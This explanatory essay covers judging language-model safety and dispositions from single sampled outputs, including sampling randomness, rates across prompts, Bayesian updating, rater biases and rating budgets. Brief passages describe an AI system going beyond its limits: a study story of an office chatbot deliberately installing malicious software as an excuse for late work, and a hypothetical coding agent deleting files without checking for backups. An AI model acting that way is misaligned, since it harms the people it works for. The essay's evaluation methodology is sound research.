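# Judging a language model's dispositions from single sampled outputs

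## Why a model answers differently each time, and what a rating can be about

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it returns an answer. The same prompt will often produce a different answer the next time, because the program picks its words partly by chance. People who judge these models for quality or safety mostly read one answer at a time, recording a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" before going on to the next. Companies, researchers and regulators then use those verdicts to make claims about the model as a whole, such as that it is safe to release or better than a competitor. Whether a verdict on one answer can support such a claim depends on how the model produces answers and on what the claim means.

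An *output* is one answer sampled from the model for one prompt. A *label* is a rater's recorded judgement of an output, and may be a category, a score, or a choice between two outputs.

### How a model draws an output

A model builds an output from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text.

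*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer asks for a refund. The model has only four next tokens to choose from, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a clarifying question and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. To pick a token, the computer lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. Most customers get their order looked up, but about one in fifty gets a denial, and a rater who reads only that output may conclude that the model tends to turn customers away.

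The software divides every score by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and one above 1 narrows them. In the refund example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 86.9% and cuts the chance of a denial to about 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, those chances are 45.3% and 7.9%. A denial is therefore roughly a hundred times more likely at the higher setting, even though the model's scores are the same. Many systems also exclude less probable tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero.

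Small chances add up over a long output. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a token that takes the text off its usual course. A 500-token output will then leave that course at least once about 39% of the time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single unusual draw can change the rest of the answer. This matters more for agents, which are systems that let a model call tools and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent that, given the same customer message, asks a question on one run, checks the account on another and recommends escalation on a third.

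### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

An obvious fix is to set the temperature to zero. Because the formula would then divide by zero, most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. With no random draw, the same prompt should give the same output.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, in giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8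 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes the order of the additions, so an output depends slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect which token scores highest, but when two tokens are almost tied for the top score, a difference in the last digit can swap them. He then ran the model with software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. The software was slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

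Rounding differences affect models more when they write out long reasoning before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and change how many questions a model gets right. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that safety labels vary too. An automated grader labelled repeated responses to harmful prompts from Llama 3.1 8B. The label changed between responses on 5.1% of the prompts at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1.

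Greedy decoding has a worse problem, which better arithmetic would not solve. In the refund example, the model looks up the order every time under greedy decoding. An evaluator could read a thousand of these outputs and never see a denial, while one in fifty customers served at temperature 1 receives one. The labels would be consistent but would describe a system that no customer uses. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, has a similar weakness. It makes a draw repeatable on hardware that the evaluator controls, but the evaluator has still seen only one draw.

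Many current models no longer let users choose the temperature, so anyone who rates them is rating random draws. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of the same error on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, and Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* reports that those two newer models ignore the setting.

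### Policies and rates

Each output is a draw from the *policy*, which is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible output a probability for each prompt. The policy includes the temperature, any trimming of the token list, and any standing instructions the operator places before the user's prompt. Changing any of these changes the policy, even if the underlying model stays the same.

Take some behaviour of interest, say giving unsafe advice. Write π(y | x) for the probability of output y to prompt x, and let u(x, y) be 1 if that output is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. The *per-prompt rate* is the probability that one output to the prompt shows the behaviour:

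p(x) = Σ π(y | x) · u(x, y), summed over all possible outputs y.

The *average rate* is the per-prompt rate averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. If q(x) is the share of prompt x in that distribution, then:

average rate = Σ q(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

Here is an invented model that meets only three prompts, each equally often.

| Prompt | Per-prompt rate of unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs expected in 100 draws |
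| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 50 |
| Average | 17% | 17 |

No prompt in the table has a rate close to 17%. The average also depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the model. If 90% of users sent prompt A, 9% sent B and 1% sent C, the average rate would fall to 0.59% without any change in the policy. An average rate quoted without its distribution of prompts is close to meaningless. Two evaluators testing the same model on different prompts can honestly report very different numbers.

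### What a label may describe

Suppose a rater reads one output to prompt C and labels it safe. People may take that label as a description of:

- this output;
- the model's behaviour on this prompt;
- the model's behaviour over all the prompts it will meet.

The label is correct for this output, but it is badly misleading as a description of the model on prompt C, where the next output is as likely to be unsafe as safe. It also misleads about the model overall, because about one in six outputs across the three prompts is unsafe.

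The error can also run the other way. On prompt B, one output in a hundred is unsafe, and some rater will get it. The label "unsafe" is then correct, even though 99 in 100 outputs to that prompt are fine. Prompt A can mislead a rater in a different way. The label "safe" is true of every output to that prompt, but a rater could confirm this a thousand times and learn nothing about prompt C.

A rater can learn more about how a model behaves on a prompt by *resampling*, which means drawing further outputs to the same prompt under the same settings, but needs other prompts to learn how it behaves elsewhere. A single label gives some evidence about both, and how much depends on what the rater had reason to believe beforehand.

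All this assumes that the label fits the output, but raters make mistakes and disagree with one another. Automated graders, which are usually language models themselves, add their own random sampling. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that it called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. On borderline items, the grader's verdicts on identical material differed in up to about half of 20 runs. Even with greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped between pass and fail.

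### What "the model does X" means

A *disposition* is a stable tendency of the policy, stated as how often it does something and on which prompts. An example is "At temperature 1, with no standing instructions, 2% of outputs to questions about drug doses recommend a harmful dose." Another evaluator could sample more outputs and find this claim wrong. "The model gives dangerous medical advice" doesn't state a disposition in this sense, because it leaves out how often the model does so and on which prompts.

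People keep using the loose version because "the model does X" can mean that it does X on average, usually, or ever. The model in the table gives unsafe outputs 17% of the time on average. No prompt has a rate above one half, so the model does not usually give unsafe outputs, but it sometimes does. Two evaluators who disagree about whether this model "gives unsafe answers" may therefore agree on every number and only mean different things by the phrase.

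Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software trims the list of tokens, every possible output has some chance of appearing. In that case, almost any model would "ever" do almost anything, taken literally, and the zero for prompt A could only be a very small number rounded down. Asking whether a model would ever do something becomes useful when we specify how often people use it. If users send prompt B 10,000 times a day, a rate of 1% means about 100 unsafe outputs daily, while a rate of one in a billion means one about every 270 years.

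People who work closely with models already make distinctions like these. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 researchers, who talked about a model's average output, its spread, the points where outputs diverge, and its outliers, which they considered rare but disproportionately important for safety. One complained that, when comparing prompts, a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B. The researchers had no agreed definition of variation in text. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if all of them feature a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Anyone measuring how often a behaviour occurs has to settle questions like this first, in order to decide which outputs show it.

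A *set-level property* is one that a collection of outputs has and no single output can show. For example, a model asked for a short biography of an invented historical figure may well call her Elara, and a rater who reads one such biography has no reason to mark it down. Reif and colleagues compared many outputs for this request and found that most of the characters were called Elara and that most of the texts shared the same sentence pattern. This sameness is a fault, but a rater can discover it only by reading several outputs together. After that, raters can count how often the name appears, as they would any other behaviour.

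### Where people label single outputs

People use labels of this kind at several points in a model's development, for different purposes. In preference training, raters choose the better of two outputs to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model so that it produces more of what raters chose. Each choice compares only two sampled outputs, but the training changes the policy that generates all of the model's outputs. Public leaderboards use similar pairs. A visitor types a prompt, reads one output from each of two models and votes, and the site combines many votes into a ranking that reflects how the models compare on average across whatever prompts visitors happened to type.

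Red-teaming is the practice of writing prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. A single unsafe output shows that the model will sometimes behave this way, which is what the tester wants to find out, but a single safe output is much weaker evidence because an attacker can send the prompt again. Staff or outside evaluators who review a model before release need to know both how often it will misbehave in ordinary use and whether it will do certain things at all. Part of this review is increasingly automated, and Tamba notes that a pass or fail on one automated test, sometimes from a single run, may decide whether a system goes into use.

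## What one label supports, and what raters take from it

Suppose a rater thinks that a model gives unsafe outputs about 1% of the time, then reads one output and correctly labels it unsafe. The rater should now raise that estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, the new estimate can be anywhere from barely above 1% to nearly 100%, depending on how much the rater thinks models differ from one another.

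### How far one label should move an estimate

Statisticians often represent a belief about a rate as a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Here, they act as imaginary counts of the unsafe and safe outputs the rater has already seen, though they don't have to be whole numbers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call them pseudocounts in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The estimated rate of unsafe outputs is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each new unsafe output adds 1 to *a*, and each new safe output adds 1 to *b*.

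All four beliefs in this table start from an estimate of 1%.

| Belief | What the rater thinks models are like | Estimate after one unsafe output | Estimate after one safe output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(0.0001, 0.0099) | Nearly every model always does it or never does | 99% | 0.01% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Most almost never do it, a few do it often | 10% | 0.91% |
| Beta(1, 99) | Rates vary moderately | 1.98% | 0.99% |
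| Beta(10, 990) | Nearly all have a rate close to 1% | 1.1% | 0.999% |

Under a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, about two thirds of models give an unsafe output less than once in a thousand draws, while about one in forty does so more than 10% of the time. An unsafe output is far more likely to come from a model with a high rate, so seeing one raises the estimate to 10%. Under a Beta(10, 990) prior, about 95% of models have rates between 0.5% and 1.7%. No models have very high rates, so the rater should attribute the output to chance and barely change the estimate.

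Beta(10, 990) also describes the beliefs of a rater who has already read a thousand outputs from this model and found ten unsafe. That rater has good reason not to be alarmed by an eleventh, but a rater new to the model lacks that reason unless they know that similar models all behave alike. An evaluator who has tested a dozen comparable models can check how much their rates of unsafe outputs vary, and should do so before deciding how alarming one bad output is.

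In every row, a safe output moves the estimate much less than an unsafe one. If *m* is the current estimate and *n* is *a* + *b*, an unsafe output raises the estimate by (1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1), and a safe one lowers it by *m* / (*n* + 1). When *m* is 1%, an unsafe output therefore moves the estimate 99 times as far, whatever *n* is. The rater also expects 99 safe outputs for every unsafe one, so the expected increases and decreases cancel out, and the asymmetry doesn't bias the estimate towards bad news. For a prompt on which the rater expects an unsafe output half the time, both labels move the estimate by the same amount.

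If one model is unsafe once in a thousand outputs and another once in ten, the second is 100 times as likely to produce an unsafe output. The first is only 1.11 times as likely to produce a safe one (99.9% against 90%), so a rater who reads a safe output learns almost nothing about which model produced it.

One unsafe output proves that the model's rate of unsafe outputs is above zero. A safe output shows only that the rate is below 100%, though a long run of them can set a useful upper limit.

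One unsafe label proves that the model can produce unsafe output only if the label is correct. If a grader catches every unsafe output but also marks 1% of harmless ones as unsafe (a 1% *false-positive rate*), and about 1% of outputs are truly unsafe, about half of its unsafe labels are mistakes. Under a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, an unsafe label from this grader should raise the estimated unsafe rate to 5.5%, instead of the 10% justified by a label known to be correct. Having someone else read the output takes little effort and will usually remove most of the doubt.

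All of this arithmetic applies to the rate that the draw came from, which depends on how the evaluator picked the prompt. If the evaluator picked it at random from the prompts that users send, the label is evidence about the average rate over those prompts. If the evaluator picked it because it looked likely to cause trouble, the label is evidence about the rate for that prompt, and any conclusion about other prompts needs a further argument. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts testing an agent built on a language model with testing a car. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave much the same way in many other situations. Nobody can assume this about the agent, and a few serious departures from its tested behavior can make its overall tendency very different.

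### When the text tells more than the label

A label omits most of what the rater read. Two outputs that recommend a harmful dose both get the label "unsafe", even if one misplaced a decimal point in an otherwise careful calculation and the other dismissed the official limit as overcautious. The first suggests that the model occasionally slips with numbers, while the second suggests that it is more likely to give unsafe answers to other questions about official limits. The label "safe" can omit as much. An output that declines to help because the user hasn't given a reason is safe, but it gives the rater grounds to send the prompt again with a reason.

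Text can also be strong evidence of what a model is able to do. If one output contains a correct forty-step proof of a new theorem, the rater needn't worry about luck, since the chance of assembling such a proof from random tokens is negligible. A failure is weaker evidence of what a model is unable to do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a model will often fail at a task and then succeed once the user rewords the request slightly. The models it describes are now old, but a failure on one wording is still compatible with success on another.

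Raters should be careful with the reasons a model gives, because the model samples those too. If the output gives its verdict first, the model writes the justification to fit a verdict it happened to sample. Another sample might well have contained an equally fluent case for the opposite verdict. Putting the reasoning first doesn't remove the problem, since another sample can reason differently and reach a different conclusion. A stated reason is worth recording as something the model sometimes writes. To find out whether it governs the model's behaviour, an evaluator has to change the circumstances the reason refers to and see whether the outputs change.

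Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people draw conclusions from details that a label leaves out. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had misunderstood the question. The wrong answers came in pairs that other parents had rated as equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. In their hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but only the first is about car seats.

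The parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more confidence in Dewey. When offered a link to either the chatbot or articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. Dreyfuss and Raux regard this reaction as an error, because Dewey's answers were mostly very useful and a bizarre mistake is weaker evidence about a chatbot's general ability than about a person's. Their argument is convincing for Dewey, but the experiment tested only one chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots that make bizarre mistakes are worse on average than those that don't.

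### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use one of a model's answers to predict how it will do on other questions. They represent this with a *human generalization function*, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), which is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, *x′*. Subtracting the probability the person assigned before seeing that answer gives its effect on their expectation.

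Vafa and colleagues used a survey to measure how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test sets, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the answer did not change the estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. As a result, the finished dataset makes people look readier to generalise than they are.

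BERT also learned to predict which answers would change people's beliefs. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions seemed to matter. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still serve people worse if it misleads them about where it will succeed. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the first may correctly conclude that it is good for arithmetic and use it only for that, while someone who tries the second may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and rely on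 it for single-variable calculus too.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. The score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful of answers that turn out wrong. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally. The researchers then considered a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, which makes wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. They conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models when mistakes have serious consequences.

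That conclusion is less reliable than the survey behind it. The scoring uses BERT's predictions of what people would believe, not the beliefs of people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. The differences in the high-stakes case are also small, and all eight models are now far out of date. I would trust the general point, that a more capable model isn't always more predictable, more than the ranking.

A larger gap, for anyone judging sampled outputs, is that the survey didn't ask participants what they would expect if the model answered the same question again. Its framework treats a model as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question, although according to a footnote it extends to models that answer at random. The results therefore concern how people generalise from one prompt to another, not whether they realise that the answer they saw could have come out differently.

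Prompt writers often judge a prompt from a single output. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied people without AI expertise writing prompts. As Reif and colleagues summarise the findings, these people routinely stopped as soon as they saw the behaviour they wanted once, or dropped a promising prompt after one failure. Suppose one prompt works 80% of the time and another 40%, and the writer tries each once. The first will look better only 48% of the time, the second will look better 8% of the time, and they will tie the other 44%. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes the same participants as drawing confident conclusions from little evidence. It adds that they avoided effective prompts even after an interviewer had shown them that these worked, so more evidence alone might not have helped them.

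Some people may not know that outputs vary. *Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of heavy users, found that most thought of language models as consistent and decisive. The belief that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt is close to the case in the top row of the table, where one output is enough to judge the disposition. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) examines what changes when people see several outputs instead of one.

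Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a laboratory experiment with school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82%. About 800 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one problem, saw whether it had solved one other problem, and estimated again. Going by the regression results, a success on a hard problem raised their estimates about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Updating this way would make sense for a school pupil, but ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem did not depend on how hard people found it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related habit called self-projection, in which people predict that an AI will choose much as they would.

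The effect of difficulty doesn't always appear. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents for a correct diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids, although a questionnaire about what participants expected from AI showed a small effect in the predicted direction. People may say they have less confidence in a tool after it fails at an easy task, but still behave the same way.

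The bids also moved surprisingly little. If participants had taken the ten attempts at face value, going from one error to five would have cut the value of an attempt from 45 cents to 25, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. Although they had other reasons for doubt because they had to write their own prompts, they don't seem to have jumped to conclusions from a handful of outputs.

### Small samples and weak evidence

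Older research on human judgement gives reasons to expect both overreaction and underreaction. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked fellow researchers to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had found a narrowly significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further group of 10 would give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%, while Tversky and Kahneman thought 48% far more reasonable. They attributed the high estimates to a belief that even a small random sample will resemble the population it came from. They named this belief after the law of large numbers, the theorem that large samples tend to resemble their populations. Their respondents had statistical training, so hiring expert raters may not solve the problem.

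Biswas and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they tested people on AI directly. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Before each task, participants said what they would believe about the assistant's accuracy if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to work out each person's *a* + *b*, and so how far each result should have moved them. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as their replies implied. People may be slow to learn from evidence, or they may overestimate beforehand how much a single result will sway them.

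The participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. If they finished one task believing the assistant was 10 points more accurate, they began the next expecting about 3 points more. Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same throughout and someone could reasonably think that a system bad at grammar is more likely to be bad at planning trips. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) offers better evidence of a mistake, because people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they weren't. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives a medical example in which doctors might assume that a model good at spotting pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general.

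*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two tendencies. In the experiment, participants guessed which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing one piece of evidence, whose strength varied. They made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. They treated the weakest evidence as though it were about twice as strong as it was. The switch from making too much of evidence to making too little of it came at evidence that should make someone 64% sure.

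The experiment's fitted curve can be applied to the two models compared earlier, one unsafe once in a thousand outputs and the other once in ten. A safe output favours the better model by 1.11 to 1, but the curve predicts that people would treat it as 1.17 to 1. An unsafe output favours the worse model by 100 to 1, but people would treat it as only about 17 to 1. If raters followed the curve, they would be slightly too reassured by safe outputs and much too relaxed about unsafe ones. Nobody has tested whether they do, and their task is different. The participants judged abstract signals whose strength they could work out, while raters have to guess how strong their evidence is.

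### Why one bad act weighs so much

Research on how people judge character suggests instead that raters will take an unsafe output very seriously. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained why in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979). People assume that an honest person will hardly ever steal, but that a thief will often behave honestly, if only because honesty is often in their interest. They therefore infer more from a theft than from an honest act, which either kind of person might do. Reeder and Brewer argued that the pattern reverses for ability, where a success reveals more than a failure. A strong chess player can lose through carelessness, but a weak one can't play a brilliant game.

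Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), most models almost never misbehave and a few do so often, which is much like what people assume about morality. It is then correct to infer a lot about a model from one unsafe output. The assumption fails when every model misbehaves occasionally, as under Beta(10, 990). An honest person doesn't steal at random on one in every hundred visits to a shop, but a sampled policy can misbehave in that way. A rater who judges a model as if it were a person may therefore mistake a chance output for evidence of bad character.

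The evidence on AI only partly fits the ability half of this account. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned most from successes on hard problems. But Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones, the opposite of what Reeder and Brewer would predict. High expectations may explain this. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants initially gave ChatGPT, on average, an 80% chance of solving each problem. From that starting point, by the same beta arithmetic as before, a failure should move the estimate four times as far as a success.

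*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) is the closest test for morality. About 720 people read a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various other immoral things. The one act of sabotage raised the average rating from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. By these averages, the rise was larger for the human, although the paper's text describes the chatbot's as larger.

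People drew broad conclusions about a chatbot from one immoral act, even about kinds of wrongdoing unrelated to software. But the story stated the chatbot's motive outright, which a rater reading a real output can't know. The experiment also had no version in which the chatbot did something admirable, so it can't show whether people infer more from bad acts than from good ones.

The act also affected what people thought of chatbot assistants in general and, in a further experiment, of AI systems in general. The same act by a human assistant didn't change what people thought of humanity. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found something similar for ordinary errors, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation, based on a calculation by either an algorithm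 or a person. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person, matching the one they had read about, was to miscalculate when doing the same job in Kentucky. The ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in computing. The gap arose because people saw algorithms as very similar to each other, and it disappeared when the researchers told them that the algorithms had little in common.

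In this effect, *algorithmic transference*, people draw conclusions about one system from another system's behavior. Longoni and colleagues didn't study whether people draw conclusions about a system from its own output, as a rater does when one output convinces them that a model is unsafe. Their finding applies more directly when a rater judges several models in one session. A bad output from one model could make the rater harsher on the next, and an evaluator can guard against this by shuffling the order of the models for each rater.

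### Judging the decision or the outcome

What a label reveals also depends on whether the rater judges what happened or what the model chose to do. Methods for training on human preferences usually assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by how much reward each one collected. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues challenged this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They proposed that people respond to *regret*, meaning how far each choice fell short of the best one available at the time:

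regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)], summed over the choices made.

Here V\*(s) is the average total reward from situation s under the best possible play, and Q\*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in s and then playing as well as possible. The lower the regret of one stretch of behaviour relative to another, the more likely a person is to prefer it.

Suppose a gamble wins 100 points with a 1% chance and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 8.9 points. One agent takes the gamble and wins, while another declines it and scores zero. Someone who judges by points prefers the agent that won, but someone who judges by regret prefers the one that declined, because its regret is zero and the winner's is 8.9.

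Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short drives through a simple grid-based game, and found that regret predicted their preferences better than reward did. But Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had found, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well. Neither experiment involved text from a language model, so we don't yet know which tendency is stronger among people who rate outputs.

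For agents, labeling outcomes and labeling decisions can give very different results. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without checking for a backup on 10% of its runs, and one in 20 of those deletions destroys something unrecoverable. A rater who labels outcomes will mark 0.5% of runs as unsafe, while one who labels decisions will mark 10%. An evaluator can detect the habit in far fewer runs with decision labels, because they don't depend on whether a backup happened to exist. Evaluators studying dispositions should therefore ask raters to judge the decision, and give them enough information about what the agent knew at the time. This keeps chance differences in the agent's environment from affecting the label, though the decision is still a single sample of the agent's behavior.

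## Dividing a rating budget among prompts, outputs and raters

An evaluator who can pay for 1,200 ratings could have raters label one output for each of 1,200 prompts, or four outputs for each of 300. The first design is better for estimating the model's average rate, even though a rater learns little about any one prompt from a single output.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose the evaluator draws N prompts at random from the prompts of interest and samples K outputs for each, and every output gets one correct label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The average of these labels estimates the average rate of unsafe outputs across the prompts of interest. The estimate can be wrong because the N prompts happen to produce unsafe outputs more or less often than average, or because the sampled outputs happen to be unsafe more or less often than is typical for those prompts.

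Write B for the *between-prompt variance*, which is the variance of the per-prompt rate from one prompt to another. A single label on a prompt with rate p has variance p(1 − p). Averaging that over all prompts gives the *within-prompt variance*, W. Taking the mean of K outputs divides the within-prompt part by K, so a prompt's mean score varies around the overall average with variance B + W/K. Taking the mean over N prompts divides everything by N:

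variance of the average = B/N + W/(NK).

The square root of this is the *standard error*. In a large study, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time.

The term B/N doesn't depend on K, so drawing more outputs per prompt doesn't reduce it. An evaluator who draws a million outputs for each of 300 prompts will know almost perfectly how the model behaves on those prompts, but will still have the uncertainty that comes from sampling only 300 prompts.

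Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which per-prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance B is then 1/12, and the within-prompt variance W, the average of p − p², is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one output per prompt, the total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. A second output halves W's contribution, which lowers the total by a third, to 1/6. Four outputs cut the total by 1/2 and six cut it by 5/9. No number of outputs can cut it by more than 2/3, because extra outputs don't reduce B, which is a third of the original total.

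These reductions look good until one counts the ratings. Six outputs per prompt need six times as many ratings, and spending those on new prompts would have cut the variance by 5/6. For a fixed total of 1,200 ratings, Miller's example gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 4 | 2.0 |
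| 100 | 12 | 3.1 |

An evaluator using four outputs per prompt would need 2,400 ratings to match the top row. The order of the rows doesn't depend on Miller's numbers, because the variance with T total ratings is (KB + W)/T, which grows with K whenever prompts differ at all. One output per prompt gives a poor estimate for each prompt, but the errors largely cancel in the average across prompts.

This assumes that the prompts are separate draws. Ten rewordings of one question about drug doses are closer to one prompt than to ten. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34.

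Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. If Miller's evenly spread rates apply and each output is a single yes or no, then at temperature zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so every rate becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error with one output per prompt stays the same, and more outputs per prompt can no longer reduce it. If the rates were instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average would also change, from 2/3 to 3/4.

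### When prompts cost something

Prompts are often not free. An expert may need an hour to write one, and a rater may need twenty minutes to read the contract that a model has summarised, after which a second summary of the same contract takes much less time to judge. Let c be the cost of a new prompt, counted in ratings. A budget worth T ratings then buys N = T/(c + K) prompts, and the variance of the average is (B + W/K)(c + K)/T. Only two parts of this depend on K once it is multiplied out: BK, which grows with K, and cW/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of outputs per prompt is

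K = √(c × W/B).

In Miller's example W/B is 2, so if adding a prompt uses as much of the budget as eight ratings, the best K is 4. A budget equivalent to 1,200 ratings then covers 100 prompts, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error would be 4.3 points with one output per prompt and 3.7 with either two or eight, so a rough guess at the best K is good enough.

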